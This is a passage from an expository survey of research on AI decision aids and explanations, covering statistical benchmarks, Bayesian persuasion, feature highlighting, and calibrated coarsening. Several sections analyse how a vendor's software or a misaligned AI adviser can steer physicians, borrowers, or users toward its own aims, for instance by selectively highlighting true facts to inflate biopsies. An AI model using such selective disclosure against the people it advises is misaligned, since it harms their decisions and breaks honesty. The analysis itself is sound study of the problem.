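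Wu and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in which participants chose when to leave for a bus. All participants saw a predicted arrival time, and most also saw some display of its uncertainty. Participants earned simulated coins under one of three payment schemes. The table compares a rational agent who always leaves at the best fixed time with one who uses the display.

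| Payment scheme | Coins per trip, fixed time | Coins per trip, with display | Fixed time as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90.1% |
| 3 | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96.4% |

The original study reported that, with a 50-dot chart, half of decisions earned more than 95% of the optimum and about 80% earned more than 90%. These figures look less impressive given that someone could average 90% to 96% without looking at the chart. The payments also gave people little reason to look. Under the first scheme, using the chart perfectly over 40 trips would have raised an expected payment of $1.98 by about six cents.

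After the experiment, the two losses indicated what needed improving. In the first scheme, participants' choices contained over 80% of the useful information in every display. In the second, they contained over 65%, except for the display with no uncertainty, where they contained 47%. In the third, they contained over 61%. Much of the shortfall was optimization loss, so people noticed that the predictions differed but chose poor departure times.

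Two limitations make these results rough. Wu and colleagues could reproduce the original payoffs only to within 100 coins, which is more than the display was worth in any scheme (at most 93 coins). In the benchmark, the single arrival time also carries as much information as the full charts. No two trips had the same average, so a rational agent could identify the whole distribution from that one number, which a passenger could not do.

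A second reanalysis shows why it helps to ask for beliefs as well as actions. In an experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021), participants decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game. Their decisions scored fairly close to the benchmark of 1.77 million simulated dollars per decision, compared with a baseline of 1.57 million. Participants also estimated the probability that the team would score more with the new player than without. Decisions based on those estimates would have scored closer to the baseline, but recalibrating the estimates raised the score considerably. People had evidently taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as that particular probability.

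### How many decisions a study needs

Wu and colleagues suggest using the value of information when choosing a sample size. Suppose a rational agent is right 70% of the time without the case information and 72% with it. People without an explanation are also right 70% of the time, and the explanation delivers half of the possible gain, raising their accuracy to 71%. For two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of decisions in each is

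n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With 0.70 and 0.71, n is about 33,000, or 65,000 decisions in total. At 20 decisions each, that means about 3,300 participants. The number rises if some people are consistently better than others. With a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same person, it nearly doubles.

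Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment had 1,600 decisions in each condition. On this imaginary task, a study of that size would have about a 10% chance of detecting the explanation's effect. The chance would be only 23% even if the explanation achieved the largest possible gain, two points. If the study found no difference, its 95% interval would run from about −3.2 to +3.2 points. That range includes both harm and the full two-point gain, so the result could not show that the explanation had failed.

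If the study with 33,000 decisions per group found no difference, the interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of zero. That result would rule out an explanation that delivers half of the possible gain, but not one that delivers a third. It also would not show how the explanation might perform on a task with more room for improvement. If the benchmark were 90% instead of 72%, half of the possible gain would be 10 points, and about 290 decisions per group would be enough to detect it.

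### Experiments as artificial games

One objection to specifying the utilities and the prior is that it makes the task artificial, since physicians don't work from a table of utilities or an exact prior. Some researchers therefore leave these details vague so that participants will rely on their own values and experience, as they would outside the laboratory.

Hullman and colleagues reply that people do not bring the goals they have in real life to an experiment. A voter may go to the polls to feel like a good citizen, but someone clicking "vote" in an online study may be guessing what the researchers want. The researchers cannot tell how closely such guesses resemble real motives. Participants can also score well only if their guesses happen to match the researchers' assumptions, which Hullman and colleagues consider both a scientific and an ethical problem.

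The reply supports their rule about when to call a decision wrong, but a well-specified task can still be unrealistic. Their own imaginary study of election forecasts shows this. Participants earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election, voting is free, and the simulation ignores their vote. No choice is better than another, so no forecast display can lead to better voting. Charging 25 cents to vote and explaining the simulation would make the problem well defined, but the best decision would be never to vote, so the experiment would measure how many people were confused about the rules.

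Researchers can design experiments to include some of the knowledge and values that people use in their real work. If physicians have relevant knowledge, a study can record their answers before they see the AI's and treat those answers as another signal, as the reliance framework does. Hullman and colleagues also suggest first running an exploratory study of what people in a job value, then giving those values to new participants as the scoring rule. A biopsy experiment could ask physicians how they weigh a missed disease against a needless procedure, and use their answers to set the score for no biopsy.

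## Explanations from a designer with its own aims

A scoring rule can record what physicians and patients value, but the company that makes the software may want something else. A vendor that earns a fee for each biopsy wants more biopsies, whether or not patients need them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, model this kind of conflict as a game between a *sender*, here the vendor, and a *receiver*, here the physician:

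1. The sender publicly commits to a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state.
2. The rule produces a message, which the sender can't change or hide.
3. The receiver, who knows the rule, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action.

The receiver is the same rational agent as in the earlier examples, and the message is an ordinary signal. But someone with a stake in the decision designed the signal.

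### How the sender finds its best rule

The receiver's beliefs after the various messages must average to the prior. If p(m) is the probability of message m, then

Σₘ p(m) · p(s | m) = Σₘ p(m, s) = p(s).

In the biopsy example, the physician's risk estimate after the test is 0.73 for 44% of patients and 0.14 for the other 56%, which averages to the estimate before the test (0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.40). A sender can therefore make the physician more worried about some patients only by making them less worried about others.

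Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, there is a rule that produces it, so the sender can choose the beliefs first and then work out the rule.

Let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes that the probability of disease is μ. The vendor gets 0 if μ is below 0.5 and one fee if μ is 0.5 or more, assuming that an indifferent physician does the biopsy. The sender can find the best rule using the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph of v. The height of this curve at the prior is the most the sender can get.

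Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.40 its height is 0.80, so the vendor can get biopsies for 80% of patients. To do this, the vendor aims for the beliefs at the two ends of the sloped part, 0 for 20% of patients and 0.5 for the other 80%.

### A vendor that earns a fee for each biopsy

Suppose the vendor's software has each patient's true diagnosis, while the physician knows only the prior and the software's recommendation rule. The software produces these beliefs by recommending a biopsy for all 40 diseased patients in every 100 and for 40 of the 60 healthy ones.

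| What the vendor reveals | Biopsies per 100 patients | Share of biopsied patients who are ill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None biopsied | 0.50 |
| Everything | 40 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Recommendations under its best rule | 80 | 50% | 0.50 |

The recommendations carry information that would be worth 0.04 under the quadratic rule, slightly more than the blood marker. But they are worth nothing for the biopsy decision, because not doing a biopsy is the best action without a recommendation and is still as good as any other action with one. The vendor could give the physician a definite reason to follow the recommendation by including 39 healthy patients instead of 40, which would make the score 0.505.

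The 20 patients the software advises not to have a biopsy are all healthy, which makes its other recommendations credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car dealer who admits to some customers that a car is wrong for them, so that the rest are just willing enough to buy it.

The vendor has less influence when the physician has information of their own. Suppose both see the test result. The physician already orders a biopsy for the 44 patients who test positive, so the vendor reveals nothing about them. Of the 56 who test negative, the vendor recommends a biopsy for the 8 who are ill and for 8 who are healthy. The total falls from 80 biopsies to 60, and the score is 0.60, the same as with the test alone.

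The vendor also does less well if it doesn't know how the physician weighs the outcomes. If a physician assigns a utility of 0.3 instead of 0.5 to skipping the biopsy, the best action without a signal is to biopsy everyone, which scores 0.40. The same recommendations raise this physician's score to 0.46 by avoiding 20 needless biopsies.

### Acceptance and selective truth

Physicians follow every recommendation in the last two rows of the table, but they gain 0.20 from full disclosure and nothing from the vendor's best rule. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that an explanation benefits its readers. Unlike the acceptance rate, the share of biopsied patients who are ill differs between the two rules.

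The vendor doesn't need to say anything false. Suppose a scan shows a shadow in all 40 diseased patients and in 40 of the healthy ones, and a second measurement tells harmful shadows from harmless ones. If the software highlights the shadow on a heatmap but omits the second measurement for every patient, the result is the same 80 biopsies.

This works only if the physician can't see the second measurement. Guo and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a biased designer can't use such a heatmap to steer a rational agent who already has all the features. Real physicians may be easier to steer, because an explanation can direct their attention even when they have the full scan.

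*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models a designer who shares the reader's aims, but suggests that highlighting true features may still work reasonably well when those aims partly differ. In the biopsy example, whether it does depends on the size of the fee. Suppose the vendor counts the patient's utility as well as its own income. A needless biopsy lowers the patient's utility by 0.5, so the vendor reveals everything if the fee is worth less than 0.5 to it, and switches to the rule with 80 biopsies if the fee is worth more.

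### Do AI products fit the model?

The model assumes that the sender commits to a rule. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that the justification for this assumption varies between applications. A school, for example, can commit by publishing its grading policy. For AI, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, treat fixing a model's weights and deploying it as a commitment. This is reasonable, but the commitment lasts only until the vendor updates the model.

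Without commitment, the vendor would be tempted to recommend a biopsy for everyone. A physician who expected this would ignore the recommendations, and the vendor would earn nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver earns the sender more than commitment does.

The physician may not know the rule even when the software's weights are fixed. A hospital that records its biopsy results could learn that half of the recommended patients are ill, which is all the physician needs to know to judge a recommendation. Someone who asks a chatbot for occasional advice has no such record. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that chatbot users come to trust the system more because they mistake claims it could make whether or not they are true for claims that can be verified. If a physician wrongly believes that the software recommends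 biopsies only for diseased patients, the vendor can recommend 100 biopsies, and the score falls to 0.40. A rational receiver who knows the rule can never score below the no-signal baseline, so Kamenica and Gentzkow take systematic harm to receivers as a sign that the receivers' rationality is limited.

The third assumption is that both sides start from the same prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops this assumption. In its example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy, but can't gain from any experiment if the two share a prior. Kamenica reports the paper's general finding that when priors differ, the sender can almost always gain, provided that the receiver's action depends only on their expectation of the state.

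A wrong prior can also harm the receiver. Suppose the physician believes that 45% of patients have the disease, when the true figure is 40%. The vendor can then recommend biopsies for 49 of the 60 healthy patients while keeping the physician's belief that a recommended patient has the disease at 0.5 or above. About 89 patients have a biopsy, and the score is 0.455. Without the software, this physician would have ordered no biopsies and scored 0.50. A physician who believes the figure is 30% does better, scoring 0.57, because the vendor can include only about 26 healthy patients.

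Real markets may also have more than one vendor. Collina and colleagues imagine a physician who consults several medical language models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favours better treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the physician's utility is a weighted average of the models' utilities. Collina and colleagues prove that under this condition, competition lets the physician do as well as with a perfectly aligned model, provided that the physician could have learned the best action from such a model. The result holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no company could gain by changing only its own rule.

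They tested how easily the condition might be met by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt stood in for the user, and up to 100 rephrasings of it stood in for different AIs. A weighted mix of the AIs' judgments matched the user's better than any single AI's did. However, the rephrased prompts had no shared financial motive. If every vendor earns a fee for each biopsy and none for avoiding one, no weighted average of their interests removes the bias toward biopsies.

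### How much a reader can gain from a misaligned AI

With a single sender, the receiver may still gain something. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) gives an upper limit on how well a person can do when answering n yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that knows all the answers. The person scores a point for each correct answer. The AI scores a point each time the person answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong.

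Let R₀ be the person's expected score from the prior alone, and R_max their highest possible score under any rule that is best for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

The AI's messages can therefore close at most half the gap between R₀ and a perfect score. Since anyone who knows the prior can expect to get at least half the answers right, R_max is at most 1.5 times R₀.

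The proof first limits the combined score of the person and the AI. On each question, they together score at most 2 points if the true answer is "yes" and at most 1 if it is "no", so a higher score for the AI leaves less for the person. The proof then finds a score that the AI can always reach by showing the true answers beside another set drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. Where the two sets differ, the person thinks both answers are equally likely and is willing to say "yes". The AI's best rule must score at least as high as this method, which limits what remains for the person.

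If the answers are independent, the person gains nothing. The biopsy example, scored by accuracy, has only one question, and the physician is right for 60% of patients with or without the vendor's recommendations. If the answers are nearly independent, the person can gain only a little. When every combination of answers is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the gain on ten questions is at most half a point.

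Correlated answers can help the person, because a message that encourages a "yes" to one question may reveal the answer to another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a set of six questions on which the person's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9 while the AI gets five "yes" answers. One of the AI's messages leaves the person certain of four of the six answers. The score rises by a factor of about 1.26, so the lowest limit on this factor that holds in every case is between 1.26 and 1.5.

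These results limit the gain from a misaligned AI but don't guarantee any gain. They assume that the AI sees every answer, that the person knows the prior and the rule, and that each correct answer counts equally. Yachbes and Tardos leave open what happens with several AIs or with an AI that is itself uncertain.

### Advice from the organisation that judges you

In *algorithmic recourse*, an organisation tells someone what they could change to get a better decision from its model. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris et al., 2021) studies a lender that keeps its assessment rule secret but recommends actions to applicants. This rule is the unknown state, and the lender wants applicants to pay off existing debt.

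Suppose approval is worth 2 more to an applicant than refusal, and paying off the debt costs 1. The applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that repaying would change the decision, and an 80% chance that the lender would approve or refuse them regardless. Without advice, the expected benefit of repaying is 0.4, which is less than the cost, so the applicant does nothing.

The lender's best policy is to recommend repayment whenever it would change the decision, and also with probability q when it would not. If π is the chance that repaying matters and c is its cost, the highest q at which applicants still follow the advice is

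q = π(2 − c) / (c(1 − π)),

or 1 if this is larger. Here q is 0.25. The lender recommends repayment 40% of the time, and half of those recommendations are useful. The expected benefit of following one is exactly 1, the same as the cost.

| What the lender reveals | Chance that the applicant repays | Applicant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The assessment rule | 20% | 0.2 |
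| Its best recommendations | 40% | 0 |

Harris and colleagues state that neither side is ever worse off in expectation. This is true for the applicant compared with having no information, but an applicant who knew the rule would do better. The lender's advantage can be very large when the action is only a small burden and rarely changes the decision. If repaying lowers the applicant's utility by 0.1 and has a 4.75% chance of changing the decision, the applicant repays 95% of the time with the lender's advice, 4.75% of the time under full disclosure, and never without advice.

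Harris and colleagues see persuasion as mostly beneficial in lending, because paying off debt is usually good for society and publishing the lending rule might help applicants game it. They accept that other organisations could use the same method to encourage harmful behaviour. In simulations based on 9,282 home-loan customers, the best recommendations gave the lender at least as much utility as full disclosure or no disclosure, and much more on average. The actions and their costs were hypothetical, and the comparison covered only the lender's utility.

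*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) looks for explanations that don't lead people to harm themselves. A simplified picture of the model can cause such harm by exaggerating the benefit of a change. For example, a driver might pay 60 for a tracking device because an explanation suggests that it will cut their insurance premium by 100, when the real cut is 40. The paper shows that avoiding such harm for everyone, whatever a change costs them, requires an explanation that never overstates the improvement, which LIME and SHAP don't ensure.

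One recommendation is to suggest an action and state the prediction that would follow from it. People who already know their current prediction can then compare the action's benefit with its cost, and will do no worse than if they had changed nothing. In the lending example, applicants would repay only when doing so changed the decision, so the lender would lose the extra repayments. But the organisation still chooses which action to suggest, and may not choose the best one for the applicant.

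## Choosing what to show a reader who draws imperfect inferences

A designer who shares the reader's aims has no reason to hide anything from a rational reader, because any partial display is a garbling of the full data and so cannot lead to better decisions on average. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove this for AI risk scores in *Calibrated Coarsening*, then ask what changes when the reader is not rational. Showing everything may not be best if readers have time for only part of a case, overlook why they are seeing that part, give the AI's advice the wrong weight, or are still learning what the evidence means.

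### Naive and sophisticated readers

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess, models software that processes a whole case, such as a long medical file, and picks out a few facts for a busy reader. The case is a list of features, X = (X₁, …, X_d). A *highlighting policy*, σ, assigns to each case a set I of at most k features, and the reader sees those features and their values. The limit k represents the reader's attention. The designer and the reader want to minimize the same expected loss.

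Every reader in the model knows how the features are distributed across cases. After a display, a *naive* reader believes

P(x | X_I = x_I),

while a *sophisticated* reader believes

P(x | X_I = x_I, σ(X) = I).

The extra condition means that the sophisticated reader knows the policy and takes into account that it selected this set, while the naive reader treats the selection as unrelated to the case.

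Suppose half of patients have marker A and, independently, half have marker B. A patient is ill exactly when both markers are present. The physician has time to look at only one marker. The utilities are the same as in the earlier biopsy example, except that skipping the biopsy has a utility of 0.4, so a biopsy is the better choice when the probability of illness is above 0.4.

If the screen shows that B is present, a naive physician puts the probability of illness at 50%, whatever the policy. A sophisticated physician's belief depends on the policy. If the software shows A when A is present and B otherwise, seeing B means that A is absent and the patient is healthy. If the software shows A when A is absent and B otherwise, seeing B means that A is present and the patient is ill.

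| Policy | Naive physician's score | Sophisticated physician's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always show A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Show A if it is present, otherwise B | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Show A if it is absent, otherwise B | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When the software shows A only if it is present, the naive physician orders needless biopsies for the quarter of patients who have B but not A. This lowers the score below the no-signal baseline, even though everything the software shows is true. When the software shows A only if it is absent, both physicians reach 0.55, the score for perfect information. The naive physician still underestimates the risk for patients who are ill, but orders the biopsy anyway.

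### Designing for the wrong reader

The best policy for a sophisticated reader can work like a secret code. Guo and Spiess give an example in which the reader must estimate two numbers. The small number is 0 or 1, the large number is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The software shows the small number if their sum is odd and the large number if it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the small number is 0 knows that the sum is odd, so the large number must be 9. Similar reasoning works for every display, so this reader makes no errors.

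A naive reader guesses the midpoint for whichever number is missing. The squared error is 20.25 when the large number is missing and 0.25 when the small one is. Each happens half of the time, so the average is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the large number. Replacing 9 with a larger odd number can make this average arbitrarily large, while the loss from always showing the large number stays at 0.25.

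A policy designed for naive readers can also be far from best for sophisticated readers. If each number is 0 or 9, no policy serves a naive reader better than always showing the same number, which gives a loss of 20.25. A sophisticated reader would have the same loss under that policy, but could lose nothing if the software showed the first number when the two were equal and the second when they differed.

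Designing for sophisticated readers when the audience is naive is the more serious mistake. A sophisticated reader with correct beliefs does at least as well on average as a naive reader who sees the same displays, so a sophisticated reader given a policy made for naive readers only misses a possible gain. A designer who doesn't know the audience and wants to limit the worst outcome should therefore design for naive readers.

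The best policy for naive readers is also easier to find. They interpret a display the same way under any policy, so the software can handle each case separately. It tries every set of up to k features, works out what the reader would do after seeing each set, and keeps the set with the lowest loss. With 43 features, there are about 13,000 sets if k is 3 and about 2.7 billion if k is 10. For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of features.

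A sophisticated reader interprets a display by considering all the cases that produce it, so changing the display for one patient changes what the reader infers about others. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when every feature is yes-or-no and k is 1, so no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time.

Their proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, dividing points into two clusters so that the points are as close as possible to their cluster's centre. They represent each point as a case and add other cases that use up all but two of the possible displays, so the cases that represent points must share the remaining two. The reader's best response to each of those two displays is the average of the points assigned to it, so finding the best policy would also find the best clusters.

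### Surprising facts and misleading ones

A policy that adapts to each case can do much better than a fixed list of features. Suppose a file covers 100 independent findings, each present in 20% of patients, and the physician wants to estimate all of them accurately but can look at only ten. A fixed list leaves 90 findings unknown, each with an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 14.4.

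If the software instead shows ten findings that are present, the total for a naive physician falls to about 9.6. This physician guesses 0.2 for everything else, which is closer to the truth for absent findings than for present ones. Guo and Spiess prove that naive readers do best when they see the values furthest from the average, provided that the features are yes-or-no and independent and the aim is to reconstruct the case. A sophisticated physician can do better if the software goes down the list in a known order and shows the first ten findings that are present. The physician then knows that every finding the software skipped is absent, which reduces the total to about 8.0.

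When features are related, showing a naive reader another true fact can make their estimates less accurate. Suppose patients are equally likely to have condition A only, condition B only or neither. If a patient has neither, learning that A is absent raises a naive physician's estimate of the probability of B from 1/3 to 1/2. The physician's total squared error across the two conditions then rises from 0.22 to 0.25.

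This doesn't contradict the rule that information can't have negative value, because the rule concerns the average over all patients. Always showing whether A is present would reduce the average error from 0.44 to 0.17. But software that sees the whole case can do better by showing the condition if the patient has one and leaving the screen blank otherwise. The average error is then 0.07 for a naive physician and zero for a sophisticated one, who knows that a blank screen means the patient has neither condition.

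### An exercise with house prices

Guo and Spiess apply these policies to 1,521 owner-occupied homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul from the American Housing Survey. The simulated reader estimates a home's market value and 43 other features, such as its size and number of bathrooms. The software may show any of the 43 but not the market value. The reader's prior is a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the same homes. Half of the loss comes from errors about the market value and half from errors about the other features. The loss is scaled to equal 1 when the software shows nothing.

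The *greedy* policy builds a separate list of features for each home, adding at each step the feature that most reduces the remaining loss. The table compares this policy with one that shows the most unusual features and with a good fixed list.

| Number of features shown | Fixed list | Most unusual features | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
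| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With ten features, the greedy policy cuts the loss by more than half compared with the fixed list, and does better than showing all 43. If the software can keep adding features until the next one would not help, it shows about 25 for a typical home and the loss falls to 0.13. Showing the most unusual features does worse than the fixed list, because this policy does not account for how features are related.

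Guo and Spiess explain the advantage over full disclosure by saying that weakly related features add noise to the reader's estimate. However, the greedy policy measures the loss using the home's actual market value, so it can choose features that happen to push the reader's estimate towards that value. A valuation tool would not have the actual value. If it chose features using only the 43 it could show, its display would be a garbling of them and could not beat full disclosure for a reader with correct beliefs. Access to the actual value also helps the greedy policy in the comparison with the fixed list.

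All the readers in the exercise were simulated. Sophisticated readers did slightly worse than naive ones on the real homes. When the greedy policy showed one feature, for example, their loss was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for naive readers. But they did better than naive readers on artificial homes drawn from the fitted distribution. Inferring something from the software's choice can therefore make a reader do worse if the reader has the wrong idea of how homes vary.

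### Replacing a score with a yes or no

A reader may see everything relevant but give the AI's advice the wrong weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose *calibrated coarsening*, which replaces a detailed score with a few broad categories. In the simplest version, the software shows only whether the score is above a threshold the reader knows.

Suppose an AI has all the information in a loan application, so a rational loan officer would approve the loan whenever the AI's probability of repayment is above 50%. A real officer might average the AI's probability with their own estimate. If their own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 60%, the average is 45% and they wrongly refuse the loan. With the same estimate of 30%, they make this mistake whenever the AI's probability is between 50% and 70%.

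Now suppose the software shows only "above 50%" or "below 50%", and the scores above 50% average 80%. After seeing "above 50%", the officer arrives at 55% and approves, which is the right decision for all of these applicants. The message works because it groups scores the officer would wrongly reject with higher scores the officer would accept.

Coarsening can also make a decision worse. An officer whose own estimate is 10% would approve a loan with an AI score of 95%, because the average of the two is 52.5%. If the officer sees only the message "above 50%", they arrive at 45% and refuse the loan.

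Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the reader's own impression of the case, the best display has just two messages, and it beats showing the full score whenever the reader's beliefs are biased. They assume that a higher score never lowers the reader's belief, and that the belief after a message is some average of the beliefs that the scores grouped under that message would have produced.

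The designer usually doesn't know the reader's impression. In that case, the best single threshold is close to the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would change their decision. This holds if moving the threshold slightly has little effect on who follows the message, and if the people who follow it have seen cases much like everyone else's.

### The experiment with loan specialists

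Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists in the United States, who averaged 12 years of experience. The applications came from the lender Home Credit, which had recorded whether each applicant repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one. The AI had all the information the specialists saw.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
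|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI every time would have been right 82% of the time. Showing the 50% threshold improved on showing the full probability by 4.0 points, or by 2.9 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The researchers had used the theory to identify this threshold in advance, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals were equally bad. The other two thresholds did no better than the full probability.

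When specialists saw the full probability, they gave too much weight to their own impressions, which added no useful information to the AI's score. For a rational agent on this task, the message "above 50%" was as useful as the full probability, because the decision depended only on whether the probability was above 50%. The coarser message would be less useful than the full probability where readers have knowledge that the AI lacks, because the right decision might then differ between a score of 51% and one of 95%.

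The benefit of coarsening may not extend to other tasks. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found none when online participants checked facts. Many loan specialists didn't want the display that worked best. When they could choose, 46% chose the full probability, 30% a yes-or-no message and 23% no AI. Many of them preferred a threshold above 50%.

People differ in how they misweight advice, so the best threshold may differ too. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from the specialists' past decisions that choosing a display for each person would change the threshold for about 45% of them and raise average accuracy by 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment that adapts the AI's signals to individual underwriters.

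### What simple rules cost the designer

A threshold is easy to explain and audit, but the best rule in theory may be neither, particularly when the designer has its own aims, as in Bayesian persuasion. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school that turns average marks into letter grades. Marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top company hires students whose expected mark is at least 80, and a second company hires those whose expected mark is at least 40. The school gains 1 for each student hired by the top company and 0.9 for each hired by the second.

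The school's best rule, though no real school would defend it, gives an A to students with marks above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to everyone else. The expected mark is exactly 80 for an A and 40 for a B, so every student gets a job and the school averages 0.925.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider only rules that divide the scale into consecutive intervals and give each interval its own message. They prove that the best such rule earns the designer at least half as much as the best unrestricted rule with the same number of messages, or at least two thirds as much if all states are equally likely. The school loses much less than these bounds allow, since giving an A for 80 or above and a B otherwise earns 0.92.

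Finding the best interval rule is NP-hard in general, but Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding one that achieves at least half the best payoff possible without the interval restriction. With m features instead of one scale, and convex regions instead of intervals, the guarantee falls to 1/(m + 1). These results all assume that the designer's payoff depends only on the reader's average estimate of the state and that the reader is rational. They measure how much payoff the designer loses by using a simple rule, but not how much that rule might help readers who would misunderstand a complicated one.

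### Readers who learn

A display that suits a reader's current understanding may not improve it. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti and Donahue (2025) study an algorithm that chooses which features a person may consider, as when an AI picks diagnostic tests and a physician makes the diagnosis. The physician starts with a less accurate idea than the algorithm of what the tests mean, but improves with repeated use. The algorithm can choose tests the physician already understands, or more informative ones that will lead to mistakes until the physician learns to read them.

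For example, suppose a physician is right 70% of the time with a familiar test. With a new test, the physician is right 60% of the time for the first 20 patients and 80% after that. Over 30 patients, the familiar test gives 21 correct diagnoses on average and the new one gives 20. Over 100 patients, the figures are 70 and 76. The new test is the better choice if the physician will use it on more than 40 patients, or on more than 20 if the physician needs only ten patients to learn it.

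Noti and Donahue find the same pattern in their model. The algorithm selects more informative features as it gives more weight to future decisions or the person learns better, and the person's predictions and understanding both improve.

Earlier work found that if features are independent, the best policy is to recommend the same ones every time. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) proves that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly when features are correlated. For example, if two tests usually agree, a physician who always sees both has little chance to learn which one matters.

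Guan and colleagues show that the best policy is to start with a varied selection of tests, so that people can learn how much weight each deserves, and then keep to one set. How long the varied phase should last depends on how strongly the features are correlated. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but planning over a shorter period and then keeping one set of tests is nearly optimal.

How well these policies would work depends on how quickly people learn from what they see. The novices in the blood-cell experiment showed little sign of learning which cells required caution. If learning is that slow, the early mistakes with an unfamiliar test could outweigh the later gains for a physician who sees few such patients.

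## Showing advice only where it is expected to help

Someone who would misuse a piece of advice may decide better without it, so in some cases it is best to show no advice. Because hiding advice can't help a rational agent, any benefit has to come from reducing the loss caused by misuse, which depends on how a particular person responds to advice.

### A rule for one disagreement

Suppose a person has answered a yes-or-no question and the AI's answer is different, so exactly one of them is right. Let q be the probability that it is the AI. If the software hides the advice, the person's answer stands and is right with probability 1 − q. If the software shows it, the person accepts it with probability a when it is right and with probability b when it is wrong. The final answer is then right with probability qa + (1 − q)(1 − b). Subtracting 1 − q gives

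gain from showing the advice = qa − (1 − q)b − k,

where k is the cost of the person's attention, measured in correct answers. The software should show the advice when

q > (b + k) / (a + b).

| Person | a | b | Show if q is above (no cost) | Show if q is above (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates poorly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Discriminates well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
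| Accepts one answer in ten, at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

People who are good at telling right advice from wrong should see more advice, because they discard most of what is wrong. If the model ignores the attention that advice takes, the threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a, so it is the same for the two people in the table who can't tell right advice from wrong. If the model counts that attention, the person who rarely accepts advice should see much less of it.

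The probability q differs from the AI's confidence because a disagreement is evidence against the AI. Suppose the AI's confidence is 80% and its errors are independent of the person's. For a person who is right 70% of the time, q is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. For one who is right 90% of the time, q is only 0.31. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the software should show this advice to the first person and hide it from the second.

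In the example of the hundred disagreements, the person without an explanation got only 58 answers right, partly because they followed the AI in 30 of the 40 cases where it was usually wrong. Explanation B raised the score to 66 by helping the person notice those cases. Hiding the advice in all 40 would raise it to 70, and doing both would bring it to about 75, close to the benchmark of 76. Sometimes it is best to hide all the advice, since Amin and colleagues found that a weak AI harms the decisions of people who count shared evidence twice if it mostly repeats what they already know.

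### Why the most accurate AI may not make the best team

A designer can also take people's responses into account when training the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who sees the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs a further λ in effort. The person is right with probability p on every case they solve and trusts the AI's stated confidence, c. Accepting is worth c − (1 − c)β and solving is worth p − (1 − p)β − λ, so the person accepts when

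c ≥ p − λ/(1 + β).

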